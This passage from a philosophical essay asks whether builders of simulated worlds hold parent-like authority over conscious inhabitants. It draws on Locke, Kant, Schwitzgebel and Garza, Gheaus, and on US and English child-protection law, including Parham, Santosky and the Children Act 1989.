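Hicks's involuntary transfer would still take place. At some point a character file that belonged to the studio would become a person, and the studio would lose ownership of it without having agreed to. That is a real loss, but the studio chose to run the file, and a theory of property that let the studio keep ownership after that point would have to allow people to own other people.

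### Franklin-Hall's defence of Locke

Franklin-Hall thinks Nozick and Okin misread the passage. On his reading, Locke was answering Filmer, who had claimed that fathers have a power like God's, and to do that he only had to show that parents are not creators. Locke was not trying to show there that parents don't own their children.

The defence depends on a distinction between creating and producing. In the theology that Locke inherited, a creator brings a thing into being from nothing and decides what kind of thing it is and what it is for, while a producer rearranges things that already have their own natures. The creator's will sets the law of nature, and a producer has only the rights that this law allows. A farmer therefore does not have a creator's power over his crops, just as a father does not have it over his son. The farmer may own and eat his crops, but he may not waste them.

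Locke rules out owning the son through a separate argument about equality. He believed that the law of nature lets human beings use plants and animals, which are lower creatures, but forbids them to use one another, because God made them all as rational beings of the same rank. The rules of property exist to divide the earth fairly among these equals, so the equals can't be part of what is divided. Franklin-Hall concludes that for Locke one person could not own another, even one he had somehow made. The trees are then no longer a problem, because the planter produces them by working with lower creatures and can own them without knowing botany.

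In a footnote, Franklin-Hall considers the world-builder's case, asking whether we would have a creator's rights over a rational being whose nature we designed through bio-engineering or artificial intelligence. He thinks Locke may have been too pessimistic in assuming that people would never know enough. Locke could perhaps have answered that we are God's workmanship, so whatever we make is also God's, and we may use it only for God's purposes. Franklin-Hall admits that this answer would make the passage about the ploughman redundant, since if everything people make belongs to God, it doesn't matter whether parents know what they are doing.

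### Could a world-builder pass Locke's test?

Locke's questions to the ploughman can be put to a world-builder. Much depends on how the builder made the minds.

| Locke's question | Parent | Builder who writes each mind by hand | Builder who trains minds on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you form the parts? | No | Yes | Only the process that formed them |
| Can you say what each part does? | No | Yes | In part |
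| Do you know when sense began? | No | No | No |
| Can you mend it? | Sometimes, with a doctor | Yes | By trial and error |
| Did you design it on purpose? | Seldom | Yes | In outline |

There is no agreed theory of consciousness, so even a programmer who had written every line of a villager's code could not say when, or whether, the villager began to feel. Every present-day builder therefore fails the third row, and Locke's test, read strictly, gives none of them a claim to authority. But it would be rash to rest the villagers' protection on their builders' ignorance, because that protection would end once somebody worked out how consciousness arises. It would also leave well-understood minds to their makers.

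Locke was wrong to concede that truly making a being might give someone authority over it. If a chemist assembled her own embryo from bottled ingredients, carried it to term and could explain every step, her daughter would have the same claims against her as any other daughter has against her mother. The chemist's knowledge would make her better able to help if something went wrong, and more to blame if she had built the fault in. Locke held that a true maker must be able to repair what they made, but that ability seems to support a duty to repair more than a right to rule.

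Without the concession, the case rests on Locke's argument about equality, which covers some inhabitants better than others. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, as Franklin-Hall reports, Locke wrote that a monkey with enough reason to handle general ideas would be subject to the moral law, and in that sense a man. A reasoning villager should count as a man for the same reason, though Locke's phrase was "corporeal rational creature" and one could question whether a villager has a body. A simulated dog that feels pain but can't reason would fall among the lower creatures. Locke counted children as equals because God evidently meant them to grow into reason, and without God it is harder to say why that potential should matter so much. An outside authority that wanted to protect everyone who can suffer would need a broader principle than Locke's.

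### Persons as products

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant held that parents may not destroy their child as if it were something they had made, or their property, because a free being cannot be a product of that kind. He thought we cannot conceive how a physical process could produce such a being.

Kant's practical point about parents doesn't depend on any mystery about how a free being comes to exist. Parents bring a person into the world without her consent and on their own initiative, so they owe it to her to make her content with her condition, as far as they can. A world-builder might object that the source code shows the process that produces a villager, so either the villager is not free or Kant was wrong about what processes can do. But children also come from physical processes, which biologists now understand far better than Kant did, and nobody concludes that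 children are things. The duty does need rewording for a world-builder, since he could fulfil it by editing a villager until she was content with anything.

Cholbi, in *How Procreation Generates Parental Rights and Obligations*, bases a theory of parenthood on the fact that children do not consent to being created. He opens with Adam's complaint in Milton's *Paradise Lost*: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay to mould me man?" Every child starts with genes, parents, a country and moral duties she did not choose, and these narrow the lives open to her. Cholbi compares this to an arranged marriage, which is objectionable even when it turns out well, because someone else has committed the person's future will. He concludes that procreation always wrongs the child a little, however loving the parents are, and that parents owe compensation.

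Parental rights come from that debt. Parents have some control over a child because they need it to feed, guide and educate her, and they can lose it if they don't use it for that purpose. Locke reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to Franklin-Hall, Locke treated parental power as an office that a guardian holds in trust for the child and forfeits by serious abuse or neglect. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, this power is only temporary. Lawyers call this kind of power fiduciary, meaning that its holder must use it for the benefit of the person subject to it.

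On Cholbi's theory, parents still owe their child a debt even if someone else makes up the child's loss, so a studio that lost control of its village might still have to pay for running it. Adoptive parents can take over the debt, and a company that bought the village presumably would too. Cholbi denies that there is a moral right to procreate but accepts a legal one, partly because preventing births would mean forced sterilisation or abortion. A state could stop a builder from starting a program without touching his body, though inspecting his computers would still invade his privacy. On Cholbi's reasoning, a state therefore has more room to restrict world-building than childbearing.

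Many readers will reject the premise that every birth is a wrong, but a theory can keep a creator's duties without it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that anyone who deliberately creates a being with human-like intelligence and feeling takes on responsibility for its welfare, as does anyone who buys and launches one. They think an employer owes too little to serve as a model and a parent comes closer. For a conscious character in a game like *The Sims*, they think the best comparison may be a god, because the player can adjust the character's psychology, send disasters, raise the dead and return to an earlier saved state. They argue that such a player would have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to ensure that the inhabitants do not suffer needlessly.

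Comparing the builder of a simulation to a god can't by itself settle whether making a being gives authority over it, because the comparison can support either answer. Locke thought God had an unlimited right over people because he had created them. The better argument is that the builder is responsible for the conditions he creates. He decides how easily his simulated villagers feel pain, what they fear and whether winter comes, and he could have decided otherwise. Unlike parents, who don't choose their child's asthma, he can't disclaim responsibility for anything he set himself or could have changed.

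### Existential debt

A builder may accept that he has duties and still say his inhabitants, on balance, owe him. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt and test it with the example of a robot with human-grade intelligence. It costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. The robot protests that it is as worthy of continued existence as he is. He calls it an ingrate, tells it to be thankful for the time it has had, and says the money is his to spend.

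The strongest support for the owner comes from a similar defence of eating humanely raised meat. A steer grazes happily on green hills until the rancher kills it. It would never have lived if he had not planned to kill it, so it could not have had the good life without the early death, and the two together are good for it. The robot's owner can likewise say that he would never have built it had he known he would be paying $10 a month for ever.

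Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer but reject the argument for the robot, which they think is closer to the case of Ana and Vijay. This couple have a son who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. Nobody else can easily be found to take him, so they kill him painlessly. Their defense is that he has nothing to resent, because he had eight good years and they would not have had him if they had known they would have to support him until eighteen. Few people will accept this. Schwitzgebel and Garza write that the boy may owe his existence to his parents, but that this is "not a callable debt".

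The couple compare their son's eight years with no life at all, but by his ninth birthday he already exists, and the choice is between his life and a boat. They also made his support conditional on their own convenience, a condition he never agreed to. Franklin-Hall allows that their argument has some force when the thing that shortens a life is bound up with the person's identity, as a congenital disease may be. It has much less when somebody merely decides to end the life. Applied to simulated worlds, this means the argument has more force for a village whose inhabitants age and die than for one whose owner shuts it down out of boredom.

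To show that common practice proves nothing about rights, Locke repeated a story from Garcilaso de la Vega's history of Peru about people who fathered children by captive women, fed them well until they were about thirteen, and then ate them. The story may well be false, but as a thought experiment it parallels the case of the steer. The children had enough to eat and would not have existed otherwise, yet nobody thinks that this gave their fathers a defence.

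The comparison with Ana and Vijay is less exact here because their obligation ends when the boy is eighteen, while a robot or a village may need maintenance for ever, and no villager can leave home and get a job outside. Paying for that indefinitely is a heavier commitment than raising a child. This is a good reason to think hard before starting, or to arrange for somebody to take over, but it doesn't mean the villagers owe their maker for their lives. Cholbi notes that parents do not owe their newborn gratitude, since the child has done nothing for them yet, but a studio whose subscribers pay to watch the villagers has already made money from them.

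### The child conceived for sale

Ana and Vijay changed their minds after their son was born. In a 1982 paper on future people, the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who instead decide everything beforehand. They live where slavery is legal and plan to have no children. A slaveholder offers them money to conceive a child who will be his slave, and they accept because they want a yacht. Kavka supposes that the child's life will be worth living, even in slavery. If the couple had refused, the child would never have existed.

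The couple seem to have done something terrible, but it is hard to say whom they have wronged. They can't have made the child worse off, because otherwise that child would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) explains with two milder cases. Marie is taking a drug that will give any child she conceives now a withered arm. She could wait three months and have a healthy child, but she conceives Amy at once. The healthy child would have been somebody else, so Marie did not make Amy worse off by not waiting. Sri has a genetic condition that will give any child of hers a serious cognitive disability, and she has a son, Aarav, whose life is worth living. Unlike Marie, Sri could not have had a healthier child by waiting.

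Philosophers have proposed several solutions, and a world-builder tests them in unusual ways:

- Kavka proposed widening Kant's rule against using people merely as means, so that it also forbids creating them merely as means. This condemns the couple and the slaveholder's bargain, and would condemn a studio that made villagers only to sell their terror. It says less about a builder with mixed motives, which most parents have too.
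- Others appeal to impersonal considerations, on which an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody in particular. Marie should have waited, and a studio that could fill its village with contented people at the same cost should not fill it with frightened ones. Sri's case is harder, as is that of a studio whose only saleable village is a hard one.
- Laura Purdy holds that nobody should have children without being able to provide clean water, nutritious food, shelter, education and medical care. As the encyclopedia points out, this seems to imply that most of the world's children should not have been born. The objection has less force against a builder, for whom clean water is a setting.
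- Cholbi says that his wrong involves no comparison. A child whose will her parents have encumbered without her authority has a complaint even if no other life was open to her. Anyone who rejects his premise about procreation will not be helped.

No solution is generally accepted, and some writers deny that Marie or Sri did anything wrong. It is still unsettled whether a builder wrongs his inhabitants by starting a world in which their lives are hard but worth living. The answer matters for Bostrom and Shulman's proposal that regulators control which minds people may create.

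The argument that a being would not otherwise have existed bears much less on how a builder treats inhabitants who already exist. Kavka's couple, who conceive a child to be sold into slavery, act at conception, but the slaveholder could free her on any day, and she would be better off. He can't defend keeping her by saying she would not otherwise have existed, because freeing her now would not undo her birth. A world-builder usually plays both parts, conceiving the inhabitants and then keeping them. He may be able to argue that the villagers could not have existed without the village's first winter, but by the second winter they already exist, and he is choosing to keep the cold on.

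## Do the reasons for trusting parents hold for a world-builder?

A studio that puts its simulated village through a second hard winter could stop claiming to own the villagers and ask only for the deference that the law gives parents. Officials leave most parental decisions about heating, food and discipline alone, even when they would have chosen differently. Judges and philosophers defend this deference on several grounds, but nearly all of these depend on facts about parents and children that may not be true of a world-builder and the inhabitants.

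### Natural affection

In the 1970s, parents in Georgia could place a child in a state mental hospital without a hearing if the hospital's superintendent agreed that the child needed treatment. In December 1975, children's average stay was 71 days at one hospital, 127 at another and 456 at a third, and the court record does not explain the difference. Children in the hospitals sued, and a federal trial court held that they had a right to a hearing before an impartial tribunal. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Parham v. J. R.* (1979).

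Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, relied on two presumptions. One is that parents have the maturity, experience and judgement that a child lacks. The other, which he thought more important, is that "natural bonds of affection" lead parents to act in their children's best interests. He accepted that abuse and neglect cases show this to be false of some parents, but he called it "repugnant to American tradition" to let the state overrule all parents because some mistreat their children. He added that a decision does not pass from parent to official just because it is risky or the child dislikes it, since the same could be true of a tonsillectomy.

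Locke also relied on parents' affection. He thought God had put so much tenderness into parents that "there is little fear" of their being too severe.

A judge who knows nothing about a mother can guess, fairly safely, that she loves her child, but nobody can yet make the same guess about a world-builder and its inhabitants. Bostrom and Shulman warn that firms and states may lack parental instincts, and these are the builders who could afford the largest worlds. The studio's directors may never have looked at the village. Some of its animators may be fond of the villagers, but one who objects to the winter can lose her job, and her wages come from subscribers who enjoy it.

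The studio could find some support in *Parham* itself. Georgia also sent its own wards to the hospitals, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that these children did not need a different procedure at the time of admission. Apparently an institution can get the benefit of the doubt as a guardian without having a parent's love for the child. But this is a weak precedent for a studio, because a child welfare department exists to look after its wards and does not make money by showing them to an audience.

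The Court limited its deference even to loving parents. Burger thought the risk of a mistaken commitment was great enough to require a "neutral factfinder", who could be a doctor on the hospital's staff. The factfinder must look into the child's background, interview the child and be free to refuse admission. Someone similarly independent must review the case periodically. A builder confines his inhabitants permanently and without a second opinion. If he deserved only as much trust as a Georgia parent, an independent person would have to interview them and review their confinement periodically.

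Burger rejected formal hearings partly because a child who had faced his parents as opponents would have to go home with them, and their help matters to his recovery. Villagers who have never heard of the studio have no such relationship with it to damage. Burger also thought that state officials and federal courts were not equipped to review such decisions by parents. This reason applies better to builders, since a builder knows his world more thoroughly than an inspector would at first. But a builder's knowledge, unlike much of what a parent knows about a child, is largely in files that an inspector could read.

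Justice Brennan distrusted the presumption of affection even in families. His separate opinion in *Parham* criticised the theory that parents act in their children's best interests and may therefore waive the children's rights. He cited a Georgia study commission's conclusion that more than half of the state's institutionalised children would not need confinement if other forms of care were available.

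Some builders will love their inhabitants, and a hobbyist who has tended one small village for ten years may love them a great deal. But affection for artificial beings is an unreliable guide to which of them deserve concern. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe how, after watching Honda's robot ASIMO dance and kick footballs at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel would have been very reluctant to shoot its head off, although he assumed it had no more feeling than his laptop. They also worry about the opposite error, in which a conscious being in a simulated world gets too little concern because the interface shows nothing to sympathise with. A builder could dote on the villagers with expressive faces and forget those he sees only as rows in a database, whereas a parent with a favourite still knows that the other child is a child.

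### Adults on their first day

Locke gave more weight to Burger's other presumption, that parents have the judgement a child lacks. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he compared parental rule to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and then drop off. He argued that children cannot yet understand the law they live under, so someone who does must choose for them. A son becomes free when he reaches the maturity that made his father free. Locke noted that English law presumed this maturity at twenty-one, and in some cases sooner.

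Locke also wrote that God made Adam an adult, with his strength and reason complete, so Adam could govern himself "from the first instant of his being". A villager who starts life as an intelligent forty-year-old is in the same position. She has no period of immaturity to supervise, so on Locke's account nobody ever acquires parental power over her. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly say that mature judgement from birth would spoil the comparison with a parent and child.

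Locke allowed lifelong guardianship for people who never become capable of reason. Their guardians must seek their good, so guardianship is a duty of care and does not justify absolute rule. A simulated dog, or a villager with a permanently childlike mind, could need a guardian on these terms. But Locke was thinking of defects that arise by accident, and a builder who designed the defect would be a poor choice of guardian.

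Modern law mostly uses age, rather than a test of reason, to decide who counts as a child. In New York, a minor is a person under eighteen. If a court applied that rule to simulated inhabitants, they would gain some useful protections. New York requires a parent, or anyone else legally responsible for a child, to take a minimum degree of care in providing food, clothing, shelter, education and medical treatment, if they can afford it. For the villagers, food and shelter might mean electricity and computing power. The state's definition of abuse covers lasting damage to emotional health, which would include the studio's reign of terror. New York also bans most work by children under fourteen, with exceptions for child performers and for picking fruit and vegetables by hand. The studio would presumably argue that the performer exception covers villagers shown to subscribers.

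The same rule would give the builder a guardian's control over people who don't need a guardian. A villager who began in 2030 with the mind of a forty-year-old would be a minor until 2048. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention the replicants of *Blade Runner*, who are made as adults with invented memories and live for several years, so under an age limit of eighteen they would all die as minors. A villager who did reach eighteen would lose her protections that day, although she would be no more able to leave the village than before.

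It is not even clear whether a court should count an inhabitant's age by the calendar inside the simulation or the one outside. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time, meaning time as the inhabitants experience it, is proportional to the speed of the computation. A village running at a thousand times normal speed would live through eighteen years in less than a week of outside time. If the court used the outside calendar, whole generations could be born and die as minors. If it used the inside calendar, it would be relying on a clock that the builder controls. The builder could also restore the village to the day before someone's eighteenth birthday as often as he liked, or copy an adult and claim that the copy was a newborn.

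A fixed age of majority works for human beings because children mature at roughly the same pace and nobody can reverse the process. The theologian Richard Hooker, whom Locke quotes on this subject, thought it was easier to recognise the age of reason by common sense than to determine it by learning. An authority for simulated inhabitants would probably have to use common sense too, judging their maturity by talking to them. An age of majority ends protection and supervision together, but the authority would have to treat them separately, because the forty-year-old villager needs protection without supervision.

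### What parents get from being parents

Burger's two presumptions concern what parents do for children. Some philosophers add that adults also have an interest in raising children. Swift (2020), in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, asks why he may raise his own child in his religion when nobody thinks he may raise yours in it. His answer appeals to "familial relationship goods", the benefits parents and children can get from their relationship. He developed this view with Harry Brighouse in *Family Values* (2014). Their reply to critics, *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), calls it a "dual-interest" approach because the interests of both child and adult help to justify the parent's authority.

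Children need close relationships with adults who have authority over them. Brighouse and Swift think that most adults who would make adequate parents also need to raise a child if they are to flourish fully. Gheaus (2021), in *The Best Available Parent*, argues against their theory but sets out the four features that are supposed to make parenthood unique:

- The child depends on the parent and cannot leave.
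- The parent is responsible for the child's wellbeing and development, to an extent that nobody is responsible for another adult.
- The parent shapes the child's beliefs and interests even without meaning to, because intimacy has that effect.
- The child loves the parent spontaneously and unconditionally.

Meeting these responsibilities teaches parents about themselves and helps them develop. On this theory, an adequate parent therefore has a right to raise a child even if someone else would do it better.

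A world-builder's inhabitants depend on him, and he is responsible for more of their lives than any parent is. The other two features are harder to find. Parenthood is challenging partly because parents shape a mind they can't control, and a builder who can open the settings and change a belief doesn't face that challenge. He also can't get spontaneous love from a villager by switching it on. If he leaves the settings alone, she will love her husband and her friends and may never have heard of him. He could write himself into the village as a neighbour and win her friendship honestly, which might be very valuable to them both, but he wouldn't need a builder's powers, such as control of the weather, to be her neighbour.

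This theory would give a builder only modest rights even if it applied to him. Brighouse and Swift argue that the goods of family life do not require the extensive rights that parents currently have, and that a child's interest in autonomy severely limits a parent's right to shape the child's values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would protect bedtime stories as essential to intimacy, but not private schools or inheritances, though all of these give some children an advantage. The encyclopedia also reports Scott Altman's objection that a state can intervene in some of a parent's decisions without ending the intimacy or the parent's role as guardian, so an interest in intimacy and guardianship may not justify leaving parents alone.

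Gheaus rejects the adult's interest altogether as a ground for authority. She starts from a principle that liberals accept in other relationships. A person may control someone else's life with their consent or for their good, within the limits set by third parties' rights, but never for the controller's own sake. Babies can't consent, so the right to raise a child belongs to whichever willing person would do it best. *The Best Available Parent* (Blog of the APA, 2026), her restatement for general readers, compares a child with an adult whose mental state makes a guardian necessary. An older sibling might greatly value the role, but that is a reason to appoint them only if it would make them a better guardian.

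Her view would change families less than one might expect, because several facts usually favour leaving children where they are. A newborn already has a relationship with the woman who carried it, an older child suffers from a change of parents, and nobody can reliably rank the candidates. To test whether the adult's interest matters apart from these facts, Gheaus imagines that storks bring babies, so there is no pregnancy and no existing bond, and that several people want the same baby. She thinks it would then seem unjust to the baby to reject the best candidate because another would get more out of being a parent.

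Critics find the consequences of Gheaus's view too hard to accept, and a reader may feel that a childless adult's great loss should outweigh a tiny gain for a baby. Gheaus replies that trivial benefits, such as slightly nicer lullabies, perhaps shouldn't count, but that protection from even small harms should. Children can be hurt in so many ways that a better parent would nearly always prevent some harm.

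Simulated inhabitants arrive much like babies brought by storks. The builder has not carried them, and they have not spent months getting used to the builder's voice. A person who shares Gheaus's reaction to the stork case should therefore conclude that the builder starts with no advantage over anyone else who would look after them.

A world-builder might say that he owes it to his inhabitants to look after them himself. Serena Olsaretti, whom Gheaus discusses, imagines someone who, for an overriding reason, pushes you into the water when you cannot swim. She argues that he ought to be willing to rescue you himself, and that leaving it to others would be disrespectful. Gheaus answers that if a faster swimmer is ready to jump in, the pusher's responsibility for the rescue gives him no right to hold her back, though he may owe her compensation.

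Matthew Clayton defends merely adequate parents differently, arguing that a person who loses a little in childhood by having such parents gains more later by being allowed to become such a parent. Gheaus objects that some children die young or never become fit to be parents. The defence fails altogether for the villagers, since none of them can expect to own a studio one day.

Gheaus's principle could still leave a builder in charge of inhabitants who do need a guardian, because it favors the best guardian available and few other people may want to pay for a stranger's village. If nobody willing is good enough, she thinks the duty may fall on society as a whole. But she also says that if children came into the world as autonomous individuals, there would be no right to parent them. By the same reasoning, even a kind builder would have no right to govern the forty-year-old.

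She also holds that a parent may have the final say on many matters but has no moral right to keep out other people whose friendship would benefit the child. A builder who seals his world keeps out everyone, including anyone whose friendship would benefit its inhabitants.

### What a parent cannot do

People who defend deference to parents are defending a limited power. Locke argued that a father has no power over his children's lives or property, and no share in a magistrate's power to punish with death. Parents also have natural limits, which are easy to overlook because every parent has had them.

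| | Parent | World-builder |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Chooses the home and usually lives in it | Sets the weather, walls and food supply from outside |
| Moods | Can comfort or frighten the child | Can set them directly |
| Memories | Can lie about the past | Can rewrite them |
| Past events | Has to live with what happened | Can restore a save point, after which nobody inside remembers |
| Time | Grows older along with the child | Can pause, slow or speed up the inhabitants' lives |
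| Departure | The child grows up and can leave | Nobody leaves unless the builder makes a way out |

Some limits on parents don't depend on the law. A father who won't heat the house is cold himself. His daughter will one day be stronger than he is, and he may need her help when he is old. As an adult, she will remember how he treated her and can tell whomever she likes. The builder of a simulated village can stay warm while its inhabitants freeze, and he need never fear what they think of him.

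Probably the greatest difference between a parent and a world-builder is that the builder can save a copy of the whole world and restart from it. Suppose he wants a villager to betray her friend. He threatens her and she refuses, so he restores that morning's copy and tries other threats, restoring it each time, until one works. She remembers one terrible morning and believes that she gave in at once. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, a hundred attempts put her through a hundred mornings of fear, and she could report only the last.

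This power has good uses too. After a fire, the builder could restore the village to the previous evening and remove the faulty stove. The fire would still have hurt people before he acted. But a builder who always used save points this way would help his inhabitants in a way no parent can, so the objection is only to leaving such a power unsupervised.

This degree of control is why Schwitzgebel and Garza prefer the god to the parent as a model for simulated worlds. They think the parent model fits best when an artificial mind could not survive without its maker's support and the maker helps shape its basic features as it grows. They suggest that if the inhabitants of a simulated world have a word for "god", it might literally refer to the person running the simulation, who launched their world, could destroy it, exists outside its space and can break the laws that usually govern it.

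Comparing the builder to a god makes trust harder to justify. Religious believers who submit to an all-powerful god generally believe that he is also perfectly good. A builder has that power over its simulated inhabitants, but nothing guarantees that it is good, and it may be a company. Societies that trust parents still outlaw child abuse, even though parents have far less power than a builder and usually have a strong instinct to use it kindly.

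### Could a builder earn the trust?

Trust in world-builders could depend on evidence instead of being presumed. Many countries already treat adoptive parents this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who want to adopt often have to undergo training and checks on their health, finances and family history. Some philosophers would license all parents. Critics answer that nobody can predict accurately enough who will abuse a child, and that the state could hardly enforce the licences without cruelty. Licences for builders would be easier to enforce, but predicting how they would behave would be at least as difficult, since nobody has experience of what sort of person runs a world well.

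A builder could offer stronger evidence than good character by giving up some of his powers. He could lock the settings for moods and memories, agree to use save points only after disasters, and let Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector confirm that he had kept his word. His position would then be closer to a parent's, and he could ask for more of a parent's freedom over small decisions. The inspector would need to return, as the reviewers do in *Parham*, because whoever controls the machine may be able to undo the locks.

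Builders may object that nobody will make worlds on these terms. Gheaus imagines people who likewise refuse to have children unless the law guarantees them custody. She replies that their argument, like the one from existential debt, would excuse any abuse that left the child with a life worth living.

Some inhabitants will really be children, and the family comparison fits them best. But a child in a simulated village will usually have parents there who love her, know more than she does, and gain what parents usually gain from raising a child. If an authority should defer to anyone about her upbringing, it should defer to her parents, since every reason for deference applies to them and none carries over to the studio that runs their world.

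A builder who raises an immature mind himself, teaching it and keeping it company for years, has a better claim. He is doing a parent's work and should have some of a parent's discretion until the mind can manage without him. Locke would have based this discretion on the builder's care rather than on his having made the mind, since he thought that a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child has as much power over it as any natural father. The hobbyist who has tended his village well for ten years may have earned some trust, but if he sells the village to the studio, the studio will have to earn trust separately.

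## How much evidence of harm lets a state step in?

An official looking at two computers from the outside could not tell the hobbyist's contented village from the studio's terrified one. A social worker outside a family's home has much the same problem, and the law deals with it by dividing intervention into steps. A teacher's worry is enough to send a caseworker to the house. Taking the child away requires stronger evidence, and ending the legal tie between parent and child may require more still. Each step has an intervention threshold, which sets the kind of harm that matters and how strong the evidence of it must be. New York's Family Court Act and England's Children Act 1989 show how two systems define these thresholds.

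### The hotline and the locked door

New York requires many professionals, including surgeons, teachers and summer camp directors, to call a state hotline when they have "reasonable cause to suspect" child abuse or maltreatment. The phrase comes from the state's Social Services Law, under the heading *Persons and officials required to report cases of suspected child abuse* on the New York State Senate's website. According to the New York State Office of Children and Family Services' *Summary Guide for Mandated Reporters in New York State* (2021), a suspicion must rest on the reporter's observations, training and experience, but it can be as simple as distrusting an explanation for an injury. Warning signs include begging for food, fear of going home, and injuries on both sides of the body, since accidents usually injure only one side. A reporter who acts out of earnest concern cannot be sued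 or prosecuted for being wrong, but a professional who fails to report a suspicion can face a criminal charge.

A caseworker must start investigating within 24 hours and decide within 60 days whether the report is "indicated" or "unfounded". If the parents refuse to cooperate, she can go to a judge under section 1034 of the Family Court Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Power to order investigations* (2014). The judge may order the parents to bring the child somewhere for an interview without them if there is reasonable cause to suspect that the child's life or health may be in danger. To let the caseworker into the home, the judge needs probable cause to believe that an abused or neglected child may be there. The standard and procedure are the same as for a police search warrant. The state therefore needs less evidence to interview a child than to enter the child's home. The New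 York State Courts' *Matter of Smith Children* draws the same contrast.

For either order, the caseworker must have a report of suspected harm and must have warned the parents that she may go to court without telling them again. If the parents refuse, she can apply, but she still needs evidence. The form judges fill in, the New York State Family Court's *Child Protective–Order on Application for Access to Child(ren) and/or Home* (2025), includes both probable cause and the denial of access to the home in the finding that supports entry. The judge also considers how serious the allegations are, how old and vulnerable the child is, and whether the person who made the report could have seen what they describe. The order must be the least intrusive one that will keep the child safe. Judges take these requests by telephone at any hour, and police may wait outside the house until the judge decides.

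### Taking a child out of the home

New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services, has trained caseworkers with its *Removal Flowchart* (2009). The first question is whether the child's life or health is in imminent danger. If not, no removal of any kind is allowed. If so, the caseworker must still ask whether reasonable efforts, such as providing services or getting the dangerous person out of the home, would make removal unnecessary.

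ACS had not always worked like this. Sharwline Nicholson sued it in 2000 for herself and her two children, and other mothers joined her. A federal trial court found that the agency routinely charged mothers with neglect because their partners had beaten them, then took their children, often without asking a judge. The federal appeals court asked New York's highest court what state law required, and Chief Judge Kaye answered for a unanimous court in *Nicholson v Scoppetta* (2004).

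Kaye described four ways to remove a child and said that an agency should turn to the more drastic ones only when the danger leaves no time for the others:

1. The parents consent in writing.
2. The agency files a petition alleging neglect or abuse, and a judge holds a hearing.
3. A judge orders removal before the agency has filed a petition, because there is no time for a hearing.
4. An official removes the child with no order at all, because there is no time even to ask for one.

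The New York State Senate's *Emergency removal without court order* lets police officers and designated social services staff remove a child, and lets doctors keep a child they are treating. They need reasonable cause to believe that staying with the parents presents an imminent danger to the child's life or health. The official must tell the parents in writing how to ask for the child back, and must pin the notice to the door if nobody is home. Kaye wrote that imminent danger must be "near or impending, not merely possible". In one case she cited, a mother had told her son several times that she would kill herself. Instead of seizing the boy, the county filed a petition and proved its case at a hearing.

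In New York, a judge who finds that a child is in real and imminent danger must still weigh that danger against the harm of removal and look for a less drastic remedy. When the state legislature was adding this requirement in 1988, the city objected that it made no sense, because removing a child from imminent risk must be in the child's best interests. Kaye answered that removal can do a child more harm than good. In a case she cited, the court ordered a father out of the house for allegedly abusing one of his four children, and left the children there. She also warned judges against using the phrase "safer course" to cover up a lack of evidence.

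### Proving neglect and ending parenthood

Emergency removal is provisional. To obtain a finding of neglect, the agency must show that it is more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence") that the child has been impaired or is in imminent danger of impairment, and that the cause is a parent's failure to provide a minimum degree of care. Kaye stressed the word minimum, "not maximum, not best, not ideal". She recalled a case about a newborn who tested positive for a drug. The test alone did not prove neglect, because it did not show that the baby was impaired or about to be. It was enough when combined with evidence that relatives had seen the mother high on cocaine during pregnancy and that she had been unable to care for her other children.

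A U.S. state needs "clear and convincing" evidence to end parental rights altogether, a standard between preponderance of the evidence and the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982). In 1973 and 1974, the social services commissioner of Ulster County, New York, removed John and Annie Santosky's three children, the first after incidents of neglect and the third three days after birth. His first attempt to end the couple's rights to them failed for lack of proof. His second succeeded under a New York law that required only a preponderance. By then the Santoskys had two more children, whom the state had left at home. At the Supreme Court hearing, a lawyer for the county agreed that he was calling the couple unfit to raise the older three but not the younger two.

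The Court sent the case back by five votes to four. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, treated a standard of proof as a decision about who should bear the risk of a mistake. A preponderance standard divides that risk almost equally. He thought this was unfair because parents could lose their children permanently, while the state had its own lawyers and experts and could call its caseworkers as witnesses. The state could also try again if it lost, as it had with the Santoskys. He added that parents in these cases are often poor or from minority groups, which leaves room for class and cultural bias. New York already required a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, to convict someone of a traffic infraction.

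Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the Court should have judged New York's procedure as a whole. The state had spent more than four years trying to prepare the Santoskys for their children's return, and it gave parents a lawyer and several hearings. He believed a lower standard of proof was fair when parents had so many other protections.

Three years later, a father whose children had been placed in care for 18 months argued that *Santosky* should protect him too. The New York Court of Appeals disagreed in *In re Tammie Z* (1985). When the state fails to end a parent's rights, the child usually stays in foster care, but when it fails to prove neglect, the child goes home. If the parent is dangerous, that mistake "may have disastrous consequences", so the court thought it reasonable to share the risk of error equally.

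### England: significant harm

The Children Act 1989 bases its protective steps on significant harm. Section 47, in *Part V Protection of Children*, requires a local authority to make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child in its area is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. If parents obstruct the enquiries, a court can order them to cooperate with an assessment. According to the Liverpool safeguarding partnership's guidance, *legal framework for child protection*, the court can make an emergency protection order instead if the circumstances warrant it.

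An emergency protection order under section 44 requires reasonable cause to believe that the child is likely to suffer significant harm unless moved or kept somewhere safe. It lasts up to eight days and can be extended once, by up to seven. Section 38 allows an interim care order while the court investigates, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the conditions for a full order are met.

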